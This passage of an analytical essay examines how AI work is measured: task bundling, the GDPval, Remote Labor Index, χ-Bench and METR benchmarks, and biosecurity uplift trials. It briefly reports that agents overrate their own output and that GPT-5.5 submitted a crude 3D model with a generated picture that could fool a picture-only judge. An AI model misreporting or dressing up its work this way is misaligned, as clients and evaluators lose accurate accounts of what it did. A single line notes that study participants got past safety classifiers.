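Now suppose AI writes better handover notes and cuts the first worker's handover time from 3 units to 2. Three separate jobs would then cost 15.5, so the firm would split the combined job in two. A score based on the three tasks would stay the same despite this change, because AI has not taken over any of them.

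Automation can also make jobs broader. According to Gans, automation tends to split a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, so that someone else can easily take over from it, and to widen a job when operating the machine requires knowledge of the surrounding work. *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a radiologist who classifies images and consults with other doctors, while someone else handles quality assurance and oversees the hospital's AI models. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital could combine consulting and oversight in one job or give them to two specialists, and these choices reward different skills.

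This is a serious problem for studies that use today's occupations to estimate how AI affects pay. In the original version of his paper on bundling, Gans showed that such a study can get the direction of the effect wrong. The error can be in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it without observing how firms have changed the jobs. A current occupation is a reasonable unit for describing this year's work, but researchers forecasting the next decade have to assume something about what the job will become.

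Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, distinguish jobs by whether an employer can reassign their tasks separately. When the employer can't, AI improves the worker's performance but doesn't remove the worker from the job.

### When a simple average is enough

An average works well when tasks produce separate results. If a clerk answers unrelated enquiries, and AI can handle 60% of them without affecting the others, 60% is a fair measure of the work AI could take over. The average needs to weight tasks by the time they take and include any time spent on checking.

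An average can also be adequate for deciding which occupations to study first. In both of Demirer and colleagues' datasets, workflows with a larger share of exposed steps also had a larger share of AI-run steps. Gans similarly recommends using exposure scores to decide where to look, then asking which tasks are bottlenecks and how firms might reorganise the work.

An average can give a good estimate of the chance of finishing if failures are rare and independent and the number of steps is known. The chance that something goes wrong is then close to the sum of the individual failure rates. For ten steps that average 99.9%, this gives a 99% chance of finishing, almost exactly what multiplying the success rates gives. Adding failure rates is much less accurate when one step is weak. For the workflow with nine steps at 99% and one at 20%, it gives 11%, while multiplying gives 18%.

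## Testing finished pieces of work

Researchers can give an AI system a whole job and judge the finished work, instead of working out how the job's steps combine. Two benchmarks of paid work, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, do this. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but its work was as good as the professional's in only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

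Size may explain part of the gap, since the Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long on average. But the benchmarks also differ in the kind of work and the software it needs, and within the Remote Labor Index, AI does no worse on the projects that take people longer.

### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI built *GDPval*, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the mainly digital occupations in each that earn the most in total wages. They counted an occupation as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, by weight, as digital. These task ratings and the threshold helped decide which occupations the benchmark covers, but they are not used in scoring.

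A GDPval task is a single assignment with a defined result, whereas an O\*NET task is a type of activity. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's work with the professional's. They see both without labels and choose the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

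By February 2026 the top score had risen to 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review published by Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.2 Pro achieved this score with 60% wins and 14% ties. A later conference poster by the benchmark's developers, also titled *GDPval*, gives roughly the same figure and treats 50% as parity with experts.

That parity line is slightly too low when ties count as successes. If two equally good workers tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and so score 57%. The early 47.6% was therefore further below parity than it looks, while 74% is well above parity on either definition.

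How ties are counted also affects how far apart the models seem. The standard GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 71%, made up of 50% wins and 21% ties. GPT-5.2 Pro leads it by 3 points if ties count and by 10 if they don't.

Newer results mostly compare AI models with each other. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark and ranks models with Elo ratings, as in chess. In its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, the 266-point gap means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work over DeepSeek's about 82% of the time. The next two models have 1857 and 1856, with margins of error of 25 and 27 points, so the top three are effectively tied.

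These ratings can't be converted into a success rate against professionals. Brand and Burnham point out that Artificial Analysis includes no human work in its comparisons and uses an AI model as the judge. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published when the company released its next generation of models in July, also gave the model-against-model rating. The 74% is for a model from December 2025, and today's best models would almost certainly score higher.

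### A standard based on what clients accept

The research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from real freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, collected 550 examples of past work and narrowed them down to 240. Each project contains the brief, the files needed to do the work and the product the freelancer made.

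One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments, which took 30 hours. Projects took 28.9 hours on average, but the median was 11.5 because a few very long projects pulled up the average. Prices were similarly uneven, with an average of $633 and a median of $200.

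Evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and give it one of three ratings:

1. It is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets that standard and is better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Partly finished work gets no credit, so an advertisement that stops halfway through the voiceover counts the same as an empty file.

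Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They switched to one overall judgement, with three evaluators voting on each project. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time, but nearly every project failed, which makes high agreement easy to reach. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

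#### Four ways to report the same results

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 animation. The benchmark's developers also report results in money, which can change the headline figure a great deal. Suppose a freelancer charges $100, $200 and $1,000 for three projects. AI completes the first two, for $5 and $10, and fails the third.

| What the headline counts | Calculation | Result |
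|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Value of the completed projects | $300 of $1,300 | 23% |
| Saving on the total bill | 1 − $1,015 / $1,300 | 22% |
| Average saving per project | (95% + 95% + 0%) / 3 | 63% |

Mazeika and colleagues define their cost measure, autoflation, as the saving on the total bill. Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, defines cost savings as an average across projects. In this example, the average is almost three times as high because it gives the $1,000 failure the same weight as the $100 success.

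### From 2.5% to about 16%

The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The best rate in July 2026 was about 16%. The table shows some of the results in between, with the number of successful projects each percentage implies.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
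| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale Labs doesn't give margins of error. Treating the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 5% for Manus and 12% to 21% for Fable 5. Chance can't explain the rise between them, but it could easily explain the one-project difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

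#### Why some reports give 16.1%

On 6 July, Clark (2026) reported the first published figure for Fable 5 as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. The current version of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%.

Fable 5's 16.1% success rate came from an incomplete run. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the team could evaluate only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The percentage implies 35 successes out of 218. Fable 5's rate on all 240 projects would have been 14.6% if it had failed the 22 missing ones and 23.8% if it had completed them.

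The real figure was unlikely to be near the top of that range. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), so there was no reason to expect Fable 5 to do much better on them. The 15.8% fits 38 successes out of 240, so the team probably finished the run later and three of the remaining 22 projects succeeded.

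Fable 5 still ranks first on the Scale Labs leaderboard, with a score of 15.8%. The leaderboard has no entries for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models in December 2026 could probably score higher.

#### Better models or better working conditions?

The agents' working conditions improved along with the models. In the first tests, agents could spend up to $30 per project. Brand and Burnham report that the agents also had a one-hour time limit and little of the relevant software. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where a project needed it, a powerful graphics processor. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run.

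The July setup also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the first agent's files and checks them against the brief as a demanding client might. The first agent then revises the work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own output.

Longer time limits alone did little for older models. Opus 4.5 had a much longer limit and more software than the first agents, but scored only 3.75%. The three models tested in July all had the critic, yet their scores ranged from 6.25% to 15.8%, so most of that difference probably comes from the models. Fable 5's larger budget could explain some of it. The July results don't include an older model with the new setup, so they don't show how much the critic and the extra time affected scores.

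#### A different judge could have tripled the score

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it so that its pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human graders' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

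The projects, deliverables and unit were the same, but the AI judge produced pass rates two to three times as high. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades, since checking a 3D model means opening it in the right program and inspecting its shape. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, untextured 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, that would have fooled a judge who looked only at the picture.

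### How much of the gap between the benchmarks comes from size

Brand and Burnham compare the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor built from tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The table shows the comparison as of February 2026.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
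| Source of the work | Experts wrote the tasks | Real freelance projects | Experts wrote the tasks, then made them harder for AI |
| Main kind of work | Research and writing | Design, video, audio and 3D | Finance, consulting and law |
| Usual output | Text and Office files | Multimedia files | Text |
| Information supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Much more than is needed |
| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a person's | Experts compare the AI's work with a person's | AI checks a list of requirements |
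| Best score | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Size isn't the main reason for the differences, because APEX-Agents has by far the shortest tasks but its score is in the middle. The low score isn't surprising, since its developers deliberately made the tasks difficult for AI and the agent has to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. Still, the result shows that two-hour tasks can be harder for AI than seven-hour ones.

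A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. If success fell with length at the constant rate that Ord once proposed, GPT-5.2's 71% on seven-hour tasks would become about 24% on 29-hour ones. It scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, about a tenth of that. The calculation treats every task as average in length and ignores the lower reasoning setting that GPT-5.2 used for the Remote Labor Index. However, half of the freelance projects took less than 12 hours, so accounting for the differences in length would probably raise the predicted score above 24% and widen the unexplained gap.

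Much of the rest probably comes from the kind of work. Models have generally been weaker with images, sound and 3D objects than with text, and the Remote Labor Index contains a lot of all three. In an early analysis of failed projects, Scale Labs found that 46% were of poor quality, such as childlike drawings, 36% were incomplete, and about 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed design from one view to the next. Some projects failed for more than one reason. The early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

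Software is another likely cause. The agents work on the Linux operating system, which can't run popular design programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so they have to use alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. They also have to operate these programs by looking at the screen and clicking, which current agents still do fairly poorly. An agent writing a report, by contrast, can do most of its work in text.

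Poor presentation can also lower scores on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt telling it to check its work carefully and view its files as images. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 points. Similar mistakes probably matter more when nearly everything the client is paying for is visual.

The grading rules explain less of the difference between the two benchmarks' results than their wording suggests. The Remote Labor Index's standard, "a reasonable client would accept it", sounds more demanding than GDPval's "wins or ties", but both require the AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index may even be more lenient in close cases, because its lowest rating is for work of "significantly lower quality", while a GDPval grader can reject work that is only slightly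 worse.

A test that isolated the effect of size would divide each of the same freelance projects into smaller assignments and have the same evaluators judge the results. Neither benchmark includes such a test, so the effect of size remains uncertain, though on this evidence it seems smaller than the combined effect of the kind of work and the tools.

### What whole projects still leave out

Even the freelance projects are much tidier than most jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that in all three benchmarks, the AI receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. It can't ask the client what they meant, show them a draft or respond to a change of plan. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also provide all the relevant files and no irrelevant ones.

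The Remote Labor Index tests the production of a deliverable from start to finish, but not the whole job of running a freelance business. Much of a freelancer's work happens before the brief is complete or after the first draft. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out projects that depend on talking to clients, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

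In an additional GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the instructions, and the models did worse. In a real job, finding that context is often part of the work.

Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores on these benchmarks to change how people work without replacing whole professions. Workers would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do. This is a reasonable reading of the benchmarks, but they don't test the rest of the job, so they don't show that AI is incapable of it.

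### Healthcare cases with handovers

Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, test some of the missing parts. Their benchmark, also written CHI-Bench, contains 75 cases from the administration of US healthcare, divided equally among three kinds of work:

- Prior authorisation: a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment.
- Utilisation management: the insurer reviews such a request.
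- Care management: a nurse contacts a patient, assesses their needs and writes a care plan.

The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare programs and has a handbook of 1,290 documents on medical rules, insurance policies and office procedures. The instructions don't list the rules that apply, so the agent has to find them. It may also have to play several roles, for example a nurse who reviews a request and then a medical director who decides on it. Some steps are conversations with simulated patients or doctors. The agent can't correct its work after handing it over.

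A program checks that the records ended up in the right state, and an AI judge checks the quality of the documents. A case counts as resolved only if it passes both checks, so a perfect letter attached to the wrong decision fails.

The best of 30 combinations of model and software was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, which resolved 28.0% of cases. The agents attempted every case three times, so the same runs support several other headlines. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. (The 38.7% is an average of the three kinds of work.)

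| Kind of work | Succeeded at least once | Average success rate | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 24.0% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Utilisation management | 44.0% | 41.3% | 40.0% |
| Care management | 48.0% | 24.0% | 4.0% |
| All cases | 38.7% | 28.0% | 18.7% |

In utilisation management, the agent succeeded or failed on mostly the same cases each time. An insurer that could tell in advance which cases the agent would complete could rely on it for those. In care management, the agent completed almost half of the cases at least once but hardly any consistently. An agent like that is useful only if someone checks the result, and some mistakes would be hard to fix because the simulation includes irreversible steps.

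An overall average can also hide a type of work that the agent can hardly do. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, resolved 20.9% of all cases. It resolved about 30% of cases in prior authorisation and utilisation management, but 1.3% in care management.

#### What happened when the cases shared a session

Chen and colleagues also had agents work through all the tasks in a single session, and performance fell to 3.8%. Doing the tasks together made each one harder, perhaps because the agent had to keep track of a much longer record of earlier work. This differs from the multiplication of success rates, because the cases concern different patients and one patient's care plan can succeed even if the previous patient's is wrong.

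The 28.0% is therefore the result for an agent that starts each case afresh, and the same agent might not be able to handle a long queue in one session. An employer can avoid much of this problem by starting a new session for every case. That is harder when the work is continuous, as for a care manager who needs to remember what a patient said last month.

Tasks that combined the work of two organisations were harder still. In a test of the whole prior authorisation process, from the doctor's request to the insurer's decision, the best agents resolved none of the cases.

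χ-Bench is closer to office work than the other benchmarks, but it is still a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the initial cases and people reviewed them. The final 75 come from a pool of 523, chosen partly for being long. With so few, the 95% range for the best result runs from about 20% to 37%. Opus 4.6 is also several releases old, so the 28.0% probably understates what current agents can do.

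### Scoring tasks by how long they take people

METR, which tests AI agents, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given probability. It scores each attempt at a task but reports the result in minutes or hours of human work.

The calculation has three steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes:

1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
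2. The AI model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

The curve is a logistic one, like the formula in Frey and Osborne's classifier. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where the chance is 80%, and it is always shorter.

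METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported the highest 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes (5 hours 20 minutes). The 95% range ran from under 3 hours to over 12. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes and o3 had one of 121.

The slope determines how much readers can infer about reliability from the 50% horizon. The table compares two hypothetical models that both have a 50% horizon of 320 minutes.

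| | Steeper curve (*b* = 1) | Flatter curve (*b* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance on a 30-minute task | 91% | 81% |
| 80% horizon | 80 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 320 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Chance on a 24-hour task | 18% | 29% |

The model with the flatter curve is less reliable on short tasks but more likely to succeed on very long ones. The 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is therefore more useful to someone who wants to hand over routine work without checking it. Someone who can try several times and recognise a good result may care more about the 50% horizon.

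A few odd failures on short tasks can also flatten the curve. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a reader pointed out that Grok 4 had failed tasks that take people two seconds, two minutes and two hours. The reader suggested that a model could greatly lengthen its 80% horizon just by avoiding failures on the shortest tasks.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and the AI may finish the same task in minutes. It doesn't mean that the AI can do every task that takes a person less than five hours, because METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering and AI research.

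#### The effect of changing the list of tasks

For its January update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. It also moved to new testing software, which had only a small effect. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs.

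Progress also looked faster, because horizon estimates rose for the newer models and fell for the older ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated time for the horizon to double fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks may have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones.

The long tasks are the least certain part of the measure. METR expected 31 of its tasks to take people at least eight hours, but people had completed timed attempts at only five of them. The times for the other 26 are estimates. Errors in those estimates could make a model's horizon wrong even if METR measured the model perfectly.

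Horizons that double every 131 days grow about sevenfold in a year, so the January values are a poor guide to models released since. METR was already running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do.

### Why long freelance projects are not harder for AI

The time-horizon measure relies on AI success rates falling as tasks take humans longer. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index by grouping projects by how long the freelancers took. For the models it examined, the success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, so the time-horizon curve fitted the data poorly. The Center did not report a horizon and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

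Its explanation is that other differences between projects matter more. Transcribing a piece of music or testing a video game may be quick for a skilled person but beyond current models. Digital art and programming can take a person many hours, while a model may finish in minutes.

This doesn't contradict METR's results for software. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in specific fields such as coding. If the mix of fields varies with project length, success could fall with length within every field and still rise overall. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 short projects and 100 long ones:

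| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Music transcription | 2 of 80 succeed (2.5%) | 0 of 20 succeed (0%) |
| Digital art | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) | 16 of 80 succeed (20%) |
| Both fields | 8 of 100 succeed (8%) | 16 of 100 succeed (16%) |

In both fields the AI does worse on long projects. But most long projects are in digital art, which it is better at, so its overall success rate is twice as high on long projects as on short ones. These numbers are invented, and the real pattern could have other causes, such as freelancers reporting their hours inaccurately. Brand and Burnham found the reported hours fairly believable because they match the prices well.

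The pattern isn't perfectly regular in METR's own tests either. According to the same LessWrong reader, Opus 4.5 succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours and about half of those that take four to sixteen. There were few tasks of these lengths, so the difference could be chance, or the two-to-four-hour tasks could have been unusually hard. Either explanation is a reason to read a horizon as a summary of results on a particular set of tasks rather than a limit the model suddenly reaches.

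The finding on freelance projects also rests on small numbers. If the 240 projects were split into four equal groups by length, Fable 5's 38 successes would average fewer than ten per group, and GPT-5.5's 15 would average fewer than four. The margin of error for Fable 5's success rate in each group would be about 9 percentage points in either direction, so a moderate fall with length could go unnoticed. The data can rule out a steep decline for Fable 5, but a gentle one may become visible once models complete more of the projects.

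## From single laboratory steps to a whole biological workflow

Small numbers of successes cause even more trouble in biology, where researchers want to know whether AI could help someone make a dangerous virus. Two studies from February 2026 measured how much AI helps novices, and their main results seem to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial in a physical laboratory, where 5.2% of participants with AI completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

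The two headline results differ partly because one is based on correct answers and the other on completed workflows. Both also depend on how the researchers scored success, and the laboratory result comes from nine people.

### What a fourfold gain in accuracy means

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience did coding tasks and longer problems, usually one each. If the researchers kept to their planned allocation, the first group gave nearly 90% of the answers.

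After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues give an odds-ratio interval for it (2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they rise by a larger multiple than the chance of success does.

The scoring rule probably made the multiple larger too. In three of the sets, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. If a list has six statements and errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 60% of the time gets the whole question right about 5% of the time. At 80% per statement, this rises to 26%, so a one-third improvement in judging statements makes the person more than five times as accurate on questions. Zhang and colleagues also gave partial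 credit in a separate analysis, and people with AI still did better, so the scoring rule doesn't explain the whole gain.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the sets scored this way, novices got 28% right with AI and 5% without it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI got 22%, though they had at most 30 minutes per question while the novices had up to 90.

The longest task, with six linked parts and a 13-hour limit, was the closest in the study to a workflow. It was also the only one of the eight benchmarks on which AI users did not do better than other participants. AI users averaged 53% and the others 58%, but with only about 15 participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key research paper, and they suspect AI offered little advantage because nobody had to search for it.

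### One laboratory trial, counted at several levels

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI as well as the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no method. Scientists judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

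The core workflow consists of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, also published the results for each task.

| What counts as success | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
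| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of AI users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the others. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which weakens this evidence. AI users also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

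The results look much better for AI at the level of steps. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks, apart from pipetting, into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them, all but the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task also counts as completing the first four. If AI encourages a few more people to start a task, the AI group can lead at every later step.

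Some steps also measure activity more than skill. In molecular cloning, AI users requested materials sooner than non-users, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Counting all requests would therefore show an uplift that would mostly or entirely disappear if only correct requests were counted.

After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that combines evidence from all five tasks and allows for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core workflow, the estimate is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

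The model's estimate for the workflow can favour AI even though fewer AI users finished it, because the model is based on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. The encouraging cell culture result therefore raises the estimate for tasks with few successes. This makes good use of limited data, but the assumption could be wrong if AI helps with some kinds of work and misleads people on others.

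### Why four people against five settles so little

Four people with AI and five without it finished the core workflow, so two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates (with AI to without) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues planned their study assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means nine or ten successes with AI instead of five. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting that doubling would require roughly 315 people per group, about four times as many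 as they had.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. The interval runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group, which rules out the gain that many specialists expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points.

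That forecast also implies a 2.25-fold gain, which the trial does not rule out. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would finish, with or without AI, but they may still have been right about the ratio between the two.

Active Site says the completion rate is low because the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without it, well below the actual 5.2% and 6.6%. The actual rates were higher partly because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, and probably also because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks.

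The product of the separate tasks' success rates also wrongly favours the AI group. About 14 AI users succeeded at virus production, but only 4 of them completed the whole core workflow, compared with 5 of about 9 in the other group. Success rates for separate tasks don't show how often the same people succeeded at every task. With numbers this small, though, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

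Even the workflow result does not come from an end-to-end test, because participants received the main ingredients for virus production instead of using what they had made in earlier tasks, and they didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain supplies. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that anyone who passed all three tasks could carry out a complete project alone.

### Other differences between the two studies

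The studies used much the same generation of AI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the model versions probably explain little of the gap. If anything, the laboratory participants had the advantage, because their models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and GPT-5 became available during the trial. Safeguards don't seem to have hindered AI users in the computer study much either, since about 90% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

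Physical work is the most obvious difference. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the need for manual skill doesn't fully explain where AI helped. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which is very hands-on, and didn't seem to help people complete molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty is in analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials.

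*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a newer analysis of the trial that suggests an explanation. A team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. The team also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

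The 5.2% is therefore a result for mid-2025 AI, and a new trial could turn out differently. However, the accuracy of advice is still a measure of single steps. Better advice would remove one bottleneck but might reveal another.

Laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, compared with 90 minutes to 13 hours per task in the computer study. The extra time allowed less trial and error than it might seem, because biological work can take days to show whether it has succeeded.

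People in both studies may also have used AI badly. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, novices with AI scored 42%, while the best model scored 61% on its own. In the laboratory, 40% of AI users never uploaded a picture, although the models could have analyzed images of their results.

Hong and colleagues found that heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture. People may ask more questions when they are struggling, so this result doesn't rule out that better use would help.

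A trial could isolate the effect of the unit of analysis by having the same people use the same models to answer questions about each laboratory task and then attempt it. Neither study did this, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between 4.16 and 0.79 (the ratio of 5.2% to 6.6%) comes from moving from answers to workflows.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier trial produced a more favourable result for AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet.

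Three people with AI and one without it finished the three-day task on their first attempt. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time. Nearly everyone passed the first day, and most failures came on the second. Three of five people with AI passed the second day, compared with one of the four people left in the group without it.

The ratio also depends on how many attempts count. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four of five with AI and two of five without it. The paper reports three of five for the group without AI, which contradicts its own description. Experts helped people who got stuck, so some participants did not succeed entirely on their own.

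Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a control group that mostly succeeds leaves little room for uplift. Hong and colleagues' trial shows that a task can also be too hard, since almost nobody in either group finished the core workflow.

The Los Alamos researchers also suggest dividing the work so that participants can start each part even if they failed the previous one. Every part would then have a full set of participants, and the trial would show which parts AI helps with. This design could not replace an end-to-end test, because participants' mistakes would not carry over into later parts.

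### Are novices the right people to test?

Many people in biosecurity worry more about trained attackers than about lone novices. Experts know what to ask and can often recognise a wrong answer, so they may benefit from a model before novices do. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Some past attackers were highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with science degrees, and US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher was behind the anthrax letters of 2001. On this view, AI may already be helping experts by the time a trial finds uplift for novices.

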